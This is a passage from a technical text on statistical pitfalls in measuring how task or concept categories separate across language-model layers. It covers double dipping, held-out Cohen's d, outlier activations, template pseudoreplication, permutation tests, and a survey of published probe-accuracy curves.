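Neuroscientists call the underlying mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues gave the standard account in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They point out that a flat boundary can always separate 100 points in 100 dimensions perfectly, even if all the points come from the same distribution. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis.

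Their main demonstration shows that researchers must split the data before selecting what to analyze. Volunteers in a scanner judged either whether pictures showed something animate or whether they were pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select the points in the brain (voxels) that differed between any two conditions, then divided the data into a training half and a test half. A classifier identified both the task and the type of object with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. When they selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object. Researchers make the same error when they use all the prompts to choose a token position, a coordinate or a layer before splitting them.

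The remedy is to fit the direction on some prompts and measure d on others. Under pure noise, the held-out d then averages zero at every layer. But held-out values have a bias of their own, which also depends on dimensionality. If the true separation is $\delta$ and the coordinates are independent with equal variance, then approximately

$$d_{\text{same prompts}} = \sqrt{\delta^2 + \frac{2p}{n}}, \qquad d_{\text{held out}} = \frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2p/n}}$$

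where $n$ counts only the training prompts in each category. The held-out value is too small because noise tilts the fitted direction away from the true one. Take a true separation of 2 and 20 training prompts per category. If the number of dimensions grows from 20 to 100 between two layers, d on the same prompts rises from 2.4 to 3.7, while the held-out d falls from 1.6 to 1.1. Neither curve shows that the separation is constant. Getting the held-out value to within 10% of the truth in 100 dimensions takes about 210 training prompts per category.

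### Reporting the best of many dimensions

Some analyses skip the projection, compute d for every coordinate and report the largest. This also capitalises on chance, though less severely. The usual standard error of d appears in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether models can control their own internal states:

$$SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{n_A+n_B}{n_A n_B} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_A+n_B)}}$$

With no true effect and n prompts in each category, the standard error of d is about $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.316 for 20 prompts per category. The largest absolute value among 2,048 independent standard normal values is typically about 3.6, which corresponds to a d of 3.6 × 0.316 = 1.14. In samples this small, d has heavier tails than a normal distribution, which raises the typical maximum to 1.25. Noise alone should therefore produce a coordinate with a d of about 1.2, which the conventional labels would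 call a large effect.

The effect size that the best coordinate reaches by chance depends only weakly on dimensionality. With 100 independent coordinates instead of 2,048, it is still 0.9. Best-coordinate curves are therefore more likely to show a high floor, which hides real effects below about 1, than a spurious rise. The same coordinate may have the largest effect at several layers in a row, but this does not confirm that the effect is real, because the residual stream can carry a chance difference from one layer to the next.

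With more prompts, the largest d expected by chance quickly becomes small. Srivastav chose the best of 150 principal components, but with at least 10,000 sentences per language, it would be only about 0.04. In small studies, the researcher has to choose the coordinate on one set of prompts and report its d on another.

### Dominant dimensions and growing vectors

Cohen's d does not change if every vector at a layer doubles in length. Growth distorts comparisons between layers when some coordinates, tokens or prompts grow much more than others.

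In many models, a few coordinates have very large activations. Li and Subramani found activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, and the collapses in dimensionality coincided with such outliers. A single outlier can hide a real difference between categories. Suppose 1,000 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 within each category, the categories are truly 2 standard deviations apart across those coordinates, and one more coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and no true difference. With 20 prompts per category, chance differences on the large coordinate dominate the difference-of-means direction, and d is roughly 0.3. Even with 2,000 prompts per category, d is only about 0.05. A curve of d across layers would dip where the outlier appears and recover where it disappears, although the information was present throughout.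 A trained probe can learn to ignore the large coordinate, which fits Li and Subramani's observation that probe accuracy stayed high in the compressed layers.

Standardising divides each coordinate by its within-category standard deviation, estimated on the training prompts. In the example, all 1,001 coordinates then count equally, and with 2,000 training prompts the held-out d recovers to 1.8. With 20 training prompts it reaches only 0.4, because the direction must then be estimated in about 1,000 equally noisy dimensions. Standardising also gives full weight to coordinates that barely vary and may not matter to the model, and it doesn't remove correlations between coordinates.

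Dividing by the spread can also reverse a trend. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured how individual neurons in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B respond to 169 elements of the Python language, at 59 points during training. The standardised response grew for 144 of the elements, while the raw response shrank for 148, because the neurons' ordinary spread was shrinking too. Wilam therefore measures the size of the response in raw units. That works for one set of neurons followed over time, but raw units are not comparable between layers. A reasonable substitute is to plot the gap and the spread as separate curves next to d, so that readers can see whether a rise in d comes from a larger gap or a smaller spread.

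Normalising each vector means dividing it by its own length. This removes differences in length between prompts, including any that carry information about the task. It works well when an outlier is large and has the same sign in every prompt. If one coordinate is about 8,000 and the rest of the vector has length 50, that coordinate becomes almost exactly 1 in every prompt, so it stops contributing variance. If the outlier appears only in some prompts, normalising makes the distortion worse, because those prompts collapse into a tight cluster of their own. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) notes that extreme activations tend to occur on punctuation and special tokens, so this is a realistic risk when only one category of prompts ends in a full stop.

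Very large activations occur most often on the first token. In six models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that this token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, starting at a fixed layer in each model. They also found that the difference from other tokens faded in the last layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's vector is nearly the same whatever the input.

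A constant vector at the first token cancels when we compare two categories if all prompts have the same length. But when researchers average over tokens, they divide the first token's contribution by the number of tokens, so its size depends on prompt length. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the first token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B reaches 310 times the length of an ordinary token's vector. In those units, it contributes 15.5 to the average of a 20-token prompt and 12.4 to the average of a 25-token prompt. The difference of 3.1 is larger than everything the other tokens contribute. If arithmetic prompts are a little longer than translation prompts, the curve will show a plateau across the affected layers that reflects only prompt length. Using only the last token, as Nabi did, avoids this problem.

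Two simple remedies for averages are to leave out the first token or to normalise every token before averaging. Gahtan and colleagues measured how similar a model's layers are to one another, and tried normalising the tokens and, separately, using the second token alone instead of the average. Without these changes, Gemma-3-12B was the only one of 16 models whose layers looked less alike than a theoretical reference. Either change made its result consistent with the others. The researchers also tried removing the largest principal components. This is risky for task categories, because the difference between two widely separated categories can itself be the largest component. Computing the components within categories reduces the risk.

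### Prompts from one template

Researchers often fill a few templates with different names and numbers. Two hundred arithmetic problems made from ten templates contain much less information than 200 written independently. Treating them as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of a leading neuroscience journal, found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%.

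A standard formula from survey statistics shows the cost. If each template supplies $m$ prompts, and two prompts from the same template have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 200 prompts, ten templates and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 19. At a participation ratio of 100, the chance value of d on the same prompts is then about 3.2, when the researcher would have expected 1.0. The correlation can also differ between layers. Early layers stay closer to the wording, so prompts from one template may well be more alike there, and the chance value would then change with depth for this reason too.

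A model can use different components for the same task depending on the prompt's template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the components that GPT-2 small uses to make a verb agree with its subject, separately for each of 1,000 prompts. The prompts fell into two groups by template. The sets of components overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. The study compared components rather than hidden states, but its results make it hard to assume that ten wordings of a task are interchangeable.

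Random splits don't test whether a direction generalises to new templates, because the same templates appear in both the training and test prompts. A direction fitted to ten templates will do well on the held-out prompts but may fail on an eleventh template.

### Neighbouring layers and the choice of a peak

Measurements at different layers are far from independent, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. A smooth curve over 32 layers is therefore weaker evidence than 32 independent measurements that agree. Gahtan and colleagues summarise the similarity between layers as an effective depth, which equals the number of layers if they are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, it was between 1.15 and 2.30. Such a low value doesn't mean that most layers are idle, because the accumulated sum would give a value just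 under 2 even if every layer added something completely unrelated to what came before. Models with random weights also scored about as low as trained ones, so the similarity comes mostly from the architecture.

Sampling errors carry over from layer to layer, so a few odd translation prompts can produce a smooth hump in d ten layers wide. But this carryover can also make differences between layers more reliable than they look. With 20 prompts per category, the standard error of a small d is 0.32. The difference between two layers would have a standard error of 0.45 if their errors were independent, but only 0.14 if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. Overlapping confidence intervals are therefore poor evidence that two layers have the same separation.

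Many papers report the layer where the effect size peaks and its value there, both taken from the same noisy curve. Suppose d is truly 1 at each of 24 layers, and each category has 20 prompts. The highest point will average 1.65 if the errors are independent and 1.2 if they are correlated at 0.9. In both cases, the location of the peak is due to chance. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes the same habit in neuroscience, where an early study openly stated that its authors chose their time windows after inspecting the recordings.

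The peak layer can also depend on which layers the researcher includes. When Wilam left out the last layer, the layer with the largest response changed for 41% of the Python elements, so those elements must have peaked in the last layer. Wilam then compared all the model's neurons together instead of layer by layer. Researchers studying depth can't do that, but they can at least report the peak with and without the last layer.

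### A procedure for the whole curve

1. Split by template. Write as many templates per category as possible, and assign each one entirely to training or to testing before looking at any hidden states. Rotate the roles so that every template serves as test material once. Wilam's probes followed this rule, with eight basic prompt structures per Python element.

2. Fit on the training templates only. This covers the direction, the standard deviations used for standardising, any components to remove and any choice of coordinate. Then compute d on the test templates at every layer.

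3. Run a permutation test at every layer. Shuffle the category labels of whole templates, repeat the previous step from the beginning, and do this $B$ times. The p-value is $(1+k)/(B+1)$, where $k$ is the number of shuffles that gave a d at least as large as the real one. To test all the layers together, express each shuffled d in standard deviations above that layer's shuffled average, and keep the largest value across layers from each shuffle. A real value, expressed in the same way, has to exceed 95% of these maxima.

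4. Bootstrap the peak. Draw templates with replacement within each category, using the same draw at every layer. Fit on the drawn templates, measure on those left out (about a third of them, with eight templates), and record which layer has the largest d. After a thousand draws, report the range of layers that contains 95% of the peaks. The same draws give an interval for the difference between any two layers.

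5. If the paper needs an effect size for one chosen layer, choose that layer inside the training set. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) does this by holding back 20% of the training data. It picks the layer that does best on that part, refits on the full training set, and scores the test set once.

6. Report power, meaning the chance that the study would have detected an effect of a given size.

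The number of templates limits how small the permutation test's p-value can be. With three templates per category, there are only ten distinct ways to divide the six between two labels, so the p-value cannot go below 0.1. The minimum is 0.029 with four per category and 0.002 with six. Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow when the sample is small. With eight structures per element, Wilam's intervals were too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5 for 33 of 188 elements, and by a factor of seven in the worst case. Adding prompts from the same templates helps little, since 56 prompts gave nearly the same profile as all 720 for the typical element.

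Shuffling labels tests whether there is any separation, but not whether training produced it. Testing that requires a comparison with the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this comparison for BERT, using probes trained on 1,000 sentences to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. The effect size relative to those copies did grow in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The pattern across layers can therefore depend on whether the baseline is guessing or an untrained network, and the untrained network is the relevant baseline for claims about what a model has learned. Neither baseline rules out vocabulary as the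 cause of the separation.

Statistical power is often low at the sample sizes common in this area. With 20 independent prompts per category and a direction fixed in advance, a test at one layer has an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.9. Correcting for tests at 24 layers raises the detectable d to about 1.3. If the 20 prompts come from four templates, and prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much information as fewer than seven independent prompts. The detectable d is then at least 1.5, even at a single layer.

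When the direction must also be estimated, simulation is the most reliable way to find the power. The researcher takes the real hidden states, shuffles the template labels, adds a difference of known size and counts how often the full procedure detects it. Each layer needs its own simulation, because held-out values shrink more where dimensionality is higher. Without this check, a researcher may conclude that a category difference emerges at layer 12 when it was already present at layer 6, where the study had too few prompts to detect it.

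## Measured separation curves across depth

Most published curves plot a linear probe's accuracy against depth, and few plot Cohen's d. Some curves rise and then stay level, some peak in the first third or the middle of the model, some have several peaks, and some fall in the last layers. The same model can produce different shapes depending on which prompts the researcher compares.

### A rise to a plateau

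Bloom's taxonomy, used in education, sorts questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they demand, from remembering a fact to creating something new. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) tested how many layers language models need to separate these levels. They used 1,128 English questions, 188 per level, from two labeled educational datasets. At each layer of four models with 32 to 36 layers, they trained a probe to predict each question's level from the last token's hidden state, then tested it on held-out questions. Guessing would give 16.7% accuracy. The probe first reached 90% at layer 2 in Qwen3-4B (6% of depth), at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and in a DeepSeek model built on Llama (13%), and at layer 11 in Gemma-3-4B (32%). Accuracy then stayed roughly constant through the last layer.

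These onset layers are approximate. With 1,128 questions, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so a curve that flattens out near 90% can cross that threshold several layers early or late by chance. A threshold of 85% or 95% would also change the onset layers and perhaps the order of the models.

Much of the accuracy comes from wording. A classifier using only weighted word counts reached 73%, since questions about remembering tend to contain "define" or "list" and questions about evaluating tend to contain "justify". Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute the probes' 17-point advantage to structure the models build. The errors partly support this, since the probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, while the word-count classifier's mistakes were more scattered. But the probes also confused applying with creating, which are three levels apart, probably because both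 kinds of question are often phrased as commands. The dataset also mixes free-form student queries with multiple-choice items, so if some levels come mainly from one source, a probe can gain accuracy just by recognising the source.

In the same study, the distance between the average hidden states of neighbouring levels keeps growing with depth in all four models. Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that the levels become increasingly separable. But these are raw distances, and probe accuracy is flat over most of the same layers, so the simpler explanation is that the hidden-state vectors get longer with depth.

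Layers may play different roles even where the accuracy curve is flat. Raimondi and Gabbrielli added the difference between two levels' averages to one model's hidden states and let it continue the text. At layers 5 and 10, the output stayed coherent and shifted towards interpretation. At layers 15 and 20, it often collapsed into repeated words, although the probe's accuracy was just as high there. This evidence is only suggestive because they judged sample outputs without scoring them.

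Older and smaller models seem to separate tasks in later layers. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, used synthetic prompts for sentiment analysis, addition and factual questions, averaged the hidden states over all tokens, and trained three-way probes on ten random splits. In GPT-2 (12 layers), accuracy rose steadily with depth. In GPT-2 Medium (24 layers), most of the gain came in the second half, and accuracy approached 90% in the final layers. DistilGPT2 has only six layers and did best at layers 5 and 6, so all three curves rise towards the end, although Raja and Vats describe DistilGPT2's peak as being in the middle.

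The GPT-2 curves may be unreliable. In a separate test of the final layer alone, Raja and Vats report 67% for DistilGPT2, 60% for GPT-2 and 73% for GPT-2 Medium. The GPT-2 Medium score is about 17 points below its layer-by-layer result. Guessing gives 33%, and sums and opinions share so little vocabulary that a classifier using only word counts should tell them apart almost perfectly. Scores this low suggest that the probes had very few prompts to learn from. The late rise in GPT-2 Medium may therefore reflect how quickly a probe can learn from a few prompts at each layer more than how far apart the tasks are.

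In other cases the plateau begins at the first layer. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) paired 19 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, with 100 questions each in 14 models. The prompts fell into five categories. For each question, the researchers subtracted the hidden state under a reference prompt from the hidden state under each system prompt, then trained a probe to identify the prompt's category from the difference. Accuracy averaged 97.8% and never fell below 85% at any layer, compared with 21% for guessing. If the researchers did not keep whole system prompts out of training, though, the task was easy, because the probe only had to recognise 19 fixed texts.

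The study also tracked centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of hidden states are arranged and equals 1 if the arrangement is the same. CKA stayed between 0.88 and 1 and dipped only at particular layers. A probe can thus detect the effect of a system prompt at every layer, even though the questions keep nearly the same positions relative to one another.

### An early or middle peak

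*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) is one of the few studies to plot Cohen's d itself. It compared prompts about short and long time horizons in models from several families, including Qwen3, Pythia and Gemma 2. In every model, Cohen's d along the probe's direction peaked between 19% and 33% of depth and then declined, as did the Fisher ratio. The peak came earliest in Gemma2-2B and latest in Pythia-12B.

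*Time in the Residual Stream* also applied a second measure to the same prompts, with very different results. This measure, borrowed from physics, is the variance of the projected values multiplied by the number of prompts. It passed a million at 83 to 97% of depth. The paper treats this apparent abrupt transition near the output as an artefact, because the hidden states grow about a hundredfold in length over the model, which multiplies the variance by about 10,000.

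After its early peak, d can fall even if the model retains the time horizon. Later layers add other information about each prompt, which increases the spread within each group. If the gap between the groups grows more slowly than this spread, d falls.

Other contrasts peak later. *StateSwap* (2026) compared multiple-choice prompts that ask for support for the options with prompts that ask for their elimination, and computed Cohen's d at an added marker token. In both Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, separation was weak in the early layers, strong in the intermediate layers and weaker again towards the end. The study therefore chose to intervene on layers 11 to 20 of Qwen's 28 (39% to 71% of depth) and layers 21 to 40 of GLM's 40. The GLM range covers the whole second half of the model, including the layers where separation fades, so the weak start is more consistent across the two models than the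 location of the peak.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) trained linear probes to predict quantities, such as the position of one object relative to another, from texts describing a spatial layout. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probes for relative position did best at layer 19 (68% of depth), where they explained 37% of the variance. The probes for tasks in which the model follows a series of moves peaked around layer 16, where they explained about 25%. Both scores fell sharply towards the final layers.

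One possible reason for such declines is that the last layers prepare the next token. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) tracked two measures across layers on three standard text-classification datasets, which cover film-review sentiment, news topics and question types. Probe accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers, while the cosine similarity between the hidden states and the unembedding vectors of the correct answers rose only in the final layers. In these tests, the classes were separable well before the hidden states aligned with the answer tokens.

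### Several peaks

Henry tracked seven concepts in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each concept, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts, and Henry computed the separation S(ℓ) at the last token of each text.

Many of the curves had more than one peak. In Pythia-1.4B, sentiment peaked once, at 42% of depth, while temporal order peaked at 17% and again at 50%. Causation in OPT-2.7B had a faint peak at 3%, a strong one at 12% and a third at 72%. Henry divides each curve at the valleys between its peaks and calls each piece a concept allocation zone. Each pairing of concept and model had 2.20 zones on average. Because the zones cover every layer, they can't show much about where a concept is absent, and a curve with one peak gives a single zone that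 spans the whole model.

The number of zones depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. Henry requires a peak to stand out by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum and merges peaks if the valley between them is shallower than 3%. With these settings, the seven concepts had ten zones in GPT-2-XL, but with a 10% threshold they had only seven, one per concept. Some of the faint peaks could be noise. If the participation ratio is 20, S(ℓ) has a standard error of about 0.02 with 250 texts per group. Even for the tallest curve in GPT-2-XL, which reaches 1.17, 3% is only 0.035, less than two standard errors. Henry's permutation test for the faintest peaks covered only five of the 28 base models (models without instruction tuning) in a follow-up study.

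When a curve has two real peaks, the directions that separate the texts at each peak are only partly aligned. Henry compared the difference-of-means directions at the early and late peaks in 34 cases. The average cosine similarity for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, where 1 means the same direction and random directions give about 0.02. The model may separate the same texts in two different ways, or one direction may rotate gradually between the peaks.

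Peaks in the first one or two layers were most common for concepts with strong word cues, such as credibility, where one text might contain "reliable" and its partner "dubious". Vocabulary is the obvious explanation for these peaks. Henry tested this by comparing the directions with the embeddings of such words and found a cosine similarity of about 0.02 at both early and late peaks, no better than random. But this test would miss a lexical signal that reaches the last token from earlier words. Attention multiplies each word's vector by a matrix before adding it to another token's, so the signal may not point in the same direction as the word's original embedding.

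Henry published seven predictions before running the full analysis. None was confirmed:

| Prediction | Verdict in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Removing a concept's direction works best in the middle of a zone | Not supported |
| Concepts peak in the same relative order in different models | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider zones | Exploratory, with only six concepts |
| Late decline is worst for concepts whose words have similar unembedding vectors | Not testable, because it assumes a single peak |
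| Directions in different models match best at corresponding depths | Deferred |
| Early peaks reflect words, late peaks reflect their combination | Not supported |
| Model family, not size, determines how often curves have several peaks | Indeterminate |

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, described the prediction about corresponding depths as supported and the prediction about order as partly supported. Version 2, from August, withdraws both verdicts. It also drops the claim that the change between early and late directions is an abrupt "phase transition", because the follow-up study found no reliable link between the valleys in S(ℓ) and the layers where the direction turns. Version 2 also drops the finding that the type of attention determines which layer gives the best probe, which held with 23 models but not with 29.

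Several numbers changed because Henry rebuilt the dataset, which had turned out to contain fewer than the stated 250 pairs. The average number of zones fell from 3.4 to 2.20. In GPT-2-XL, the main peak for credibility moved from layer 29 to layer 45, or from 60% to 94% of depth, and causation lost its second peak. So where a peak falls can depend heavily on the exact texts, even with a couple of hundred pairs. In a check on four models, replacing Claude's pairs with pairs from 14 different models moved the peaks by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth.

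In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT families, ablation, which here means removing the part of the hidden state that lies along the concept's direction, worked best after a zone rather than in the middle of it, as Henry had expected. It suppressed the concept about equally well at any later layer and did the least damage to the model's other abilities near the end. The height of a peak also poorly predicted the effect of ablation. Ablating some prominent early peaks had almost no effect, while ablating less prominent late ones reduced separation by about 30%.

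Ablation at faint peaks reduced separation by at least 20 percentage points in 98% of cases, compared with 28% for layers far from any peak. This comparison is partly circular, as Henry acknowledges, because removing the difference-of-means direction eliminates the gap at that layer by construction, and layers chosen for a large gap have more of it to remove. A small behavioural test avoided this problem by using the model's next-token predictions. Ablation affected them in nearly all the models, but ablating at the peak was no more effective than ablating at a matched layer elsewhere.

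The peak may not be the best layer for reading the concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry's companion paper, reports that the direction can still be rotating at the layer where separation is greatest. A probe from just beyond the zone did better than one from the peak in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model. When the comparison controlled for depth, that fell to 263 of 493, which is close to chance, so most of the benefit came from using a deeper layer, regardless of where the direction settled.

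### A fall in the last layers

In the study closest to the running example of arithmetic and translation, *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens (2026) found that probes for task categories in Mistral-7B lost accuracy in the late layers. Llama-8B stood out instead for a stronger concentration of confidence. Bouwens recorded 215 prompts from 16 task categories in four instruction-tuned models and trained 128 probes. With about 13 prompts per category, Bouwens describes these patterns but makes no claim about the mechanism.

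A late fall in separation could be real if prompts from several categories call for the same first word, such as "The" or "To", because their last-token representations may become more alike as the model prepares to produce it. The typical fall seems mild in Henry's curves, where separation in the last layer averaged 85% of its value at the final peak. That figure overstates the decline a little, because values measured after a point chosen for being the highest will usually be lower.

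A fall in separation can also come from how it is measured, as a small study of idioms illustrates. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) compared 20 conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside", with 20 idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet", in two models of about a billion parameters each. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens, kept 15 coordinates per layer, and trained a probe on them. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose sharply to 0.975 at layers 12 to 16. In Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at the input, at 0.85, and fell unevenly towards chance at the final layer. With 40 sentences, 0.975 is one error (95% interval roughly 0.87 to 1.00) and 0.85 is six (roughly 0.71 to 0.93).

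In Gemma, the distance between the two group averages grew with depth up to layer 25, even though the probe got worse over the same layers. The two measures can disagree because the distance doesn't account for the spread within each group. Suppose the groups are 1 unit apart at an early layer with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10 units apart at a later layer with a standard deviation of 50. The distance has grown tenfold, but d has dropped from 2 to 0.2, and the accuracy of a midpoint cut-off has dropped from 84% to 54%. Even with no true difference between the groups, chance would move their averages further apart as the spread grew.

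Bollepally and colleagues suggest that Gemma's deeper layers still represent the category, but in a form that a linear probe can't easily read. A simpler explanation is their choice of coordinates. At each layer they kept the 15 coordinates with the heaviest weights in the leading principal components. These are the coordinates that vary most, whether or not the variation is related to idioms. If a few coordinates have very large values unrelated to idioms, they take the place of more useful ones. A probe using all 1,152 coordinates might show no decline.

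Before the first layer, the average over a sentence's tokens contains only the embeddings of its words, with no context, so Gemma's 0.85 there comes from vocabulary. Llama's probe did worse at this point, even though Llama received the same 40 sentences and therefore the same vocabulary, apart from small differences in how the two models split words into tokens. At least part of the contrast between the models may therefore come from which coordinates the selection happened to keep.

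Even the sudden drop in Gemma's distance at the output may come from rescaling. For both models, the *Transformers* library returns the last hidden state after the model's final rescaling, while the earlier ones are unscaled. The raw distance can therefore change abruptly at the output without any change in separation.

In a supplementary analysis, Bollepally and colleagues computed Cohen's d for every coordinate and averaged it over the layers. The highest average was 1.94 in Llama and 1.24 in Gemma, which they take as a sign that Llama represents the distinction more robustly. If coordinates were independent, the highest d at a single layer with 20 sentences per group would typically reach 1.25 by chance among Llama's 2,048 coordinates and 1.18 among Gemma's 1,152.

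Llama's 1.94 is clearly above that level, but Gemma's 1.24 is not. Averaging over layers complicates the comparison because it cancels some of the noise. If chance differences were perfectly correlated between layers, the typical maximum for Gemma would stay at 1.18. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be roughly 0.8, and 1.24 would look more like a real effect.

Averaging across layers also puts Gemma at a disadvantage. Its most variable coordinates changed from layer to layer, while Llama's tended to recur. If the coordinates that separate idioms behave the same way, each Gemma layer could contain one with a d near 2, even though no single coordinate would average more than a fraction of that. Each figure is also one number for the whole model, so neither shows how separation develops with depth.

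### The order of the categories

If tasks reliably became readable in a certain order, that order would be evidence about how models process them. Bouwens found that some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable earlier than others, and that this held broadly across the four models. A finer ranking depended heavily on how the activations were scaled. The original ranking, which used standardised activations, had a correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations and 0.101 with the ranking from hidden states scaled to length 1.

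Sixteen categories are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. After Fisher's transformation, which makes the distribution of correlations roughly normal, the standard error is about 1/√13, or 0.28. A correlation of 0.287 then has a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.69. Bouwens reports that the true correlation between two models' rankings would have to be about 0.65 for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Bouwens therefore sorts the categories only into early, middle and late.

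Rescaling can change the ranking because probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights. With raw activations, the penalty hardly restrains coordinates with large values, since they need only small weights. It also restrains the whole probe less in deeper layers, where the hidden states are longer. Scaling each hidden state to length 1 makes the penalty restrain the probe more, because a typical coordinate becomes small (about 0.016 in a model with 4,096 coordinates) and needs a large weight. Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, so the penalty no longer favours those with large values. A category whose signal lies in a few large coordinates will therefore seem to emerge early under one procedure and later under another.

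Henry's result also depended on a choice in the analysis, in this case where to place each concept. Placing each concept at its most prominent zone, according to a score that combines height, width and other properties, gave a median rank correlation of only 0.05 between the order in individual models and the average order across 29 models. Placing each concept at its tallest peak gave a median of 0.43 on the same data. Henry reports the lower figure as the main result because it follows the final definition of a zone. The follow-up study, with 17 concepts in 28 models, used the tallest peak and found a median of 0.40, with a positive correlation in 27 models. A loose common order probably exists when the concepts are numerous and varied, but seven or sixteen categories are not enough to establish it, particularly when the result depends this much on the analysis.

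### Why onset depends on the contrast

In nearly all these studies, a probe or an effect size shows some difference between groups well before the last third of the model. The studies differ much more in the first layer where it appears and in how it changes in later layers. Much of this variation comes from which groups each study compares.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire, each of which belongs to one of the Big Five personality traits. They ran the statements through seven instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes to predict the trait from the last token, leaving out one statement at a time for testing. Accuracy rose steeply, was high by about 20% of depth, and stayed high to the end. Smaller and larger models from the same family had very similar curves.

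Earlier persona studies located personality in the middle and later layers. Harada and Hamada attribute the discrepancy to the task. The persona studies examined models answering in character, so the groups differed in how the model was about to behave. In the questionnaire study, the model only had to identify which trait a statement describes. A statement about being talkative nearly names extraversion, so a model can recognise the trait from a few words. The prompt also listed the five traits and told the model to choose one, which made distinguishing the traits useful from the start.

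Even for these 60 statements, the shape of the curve depended on the measure. Harada and Hamada also computed silhouette scores after applying UMAP, a method that reduces hidden states to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together where possible. These scores tended to fall with depth as the traits mixed, but the probes stayed accurate. A two-dimensional map can show only the most prominent structure in the data, and in later layers that was apparently something other than the trait.

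In spatial tasks, too, the depth at which representations separate depends on what is being contrasted. In Bouwens's study, spatial navigation prompts could be distinguished from other categories in relatively early layers. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, the positions of objects were most readable at 57 to 68% of depth. A few words like "left" and "north" may be enough to identify a navigation problem, but working out where something ends up requires combining several statements.

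Researchers can also build text pairs that capture a different contrast from the one they intended, so an accurate curve can describe the wrong distinction. In Henry's follow-up study, human raters found that many of the moral valence pairs contrasted good behaviour with bad instead of morally charged texts with neutral ones. None of the ten pairs they rated for this concept was clean.

For arithmetic and translation prompts with their usual vocabulary, the onset should come at or near the first layer, because digits and language names are enough to tell the two tasks apart. In the same model, the onset would probably come later for addition and subtraction problems that use the same words and numbers in a different order.

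## How layers build a task representation, and whether later layers use it

A layer can raise Cohen's d by moving the two category means apart, by reducing the spread within the categories, or by doing both. If $g_\ell$ is the gap and $s_\ell$ the spread after layer $\ell$, then

$$\log\frac{d_{\ell+1}}{d_\ell} = \log\frac{g_{\ell+1}}{g_\ell} - \log\frac{s_{\ell+1}}{s_\ell}$$

In the earlier comparison of two layers, the gap grew by a factor of 10 and the spread by a factor of 2.5, so d grew by a factor of 4. In natural logarithms, the gap adds 2.30 and the spread subtracts 0.92, which leaves 1.39. The whole rise in d seems to come from the gap, since the larger spread lowered d.

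Vector length can change that interpretation. Suppose the hidden states also became three times as long between the two layers. Relative to their length, the gap then grew 3.3 times and the spread shrank by a sixth, so both changes raised d. The relative measurements are usually the better guide, because each layer rescales its input before using it. Plotting the typical vector length next to the gap and the spread lets readers calculate both the absolute and relative changes.

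The two terms are easiest to tell apart along a single axis, such as the later layer's difference-of-means direction, applied to the hidden states before and after the layer. Since a layer only adds an update to each hidden state, the new gap is the old gap plus the gap between the two categories' average updates. The spread follows

$$s_{\ell+1}^2 = s_\ell^2 + s_u^2 + 2c$$

where $s_u$ is the spread of the updates within categories and $c$ is their covariance with the existing hidden states. An update unrelated to the existing variation can only increase the spread. To reduce it, the layer has to write something that cancels variation within the categories but leaves the gap between them. Halving every value along the axis would not raise d, because the gap would halve too. The layer could instead use a second coordinate with the same noise. In the earlier example of two correlated coordinates,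 subtracting 0.8 times the second one cut the spread from 1 to 0.6 and left the gap unchanged.

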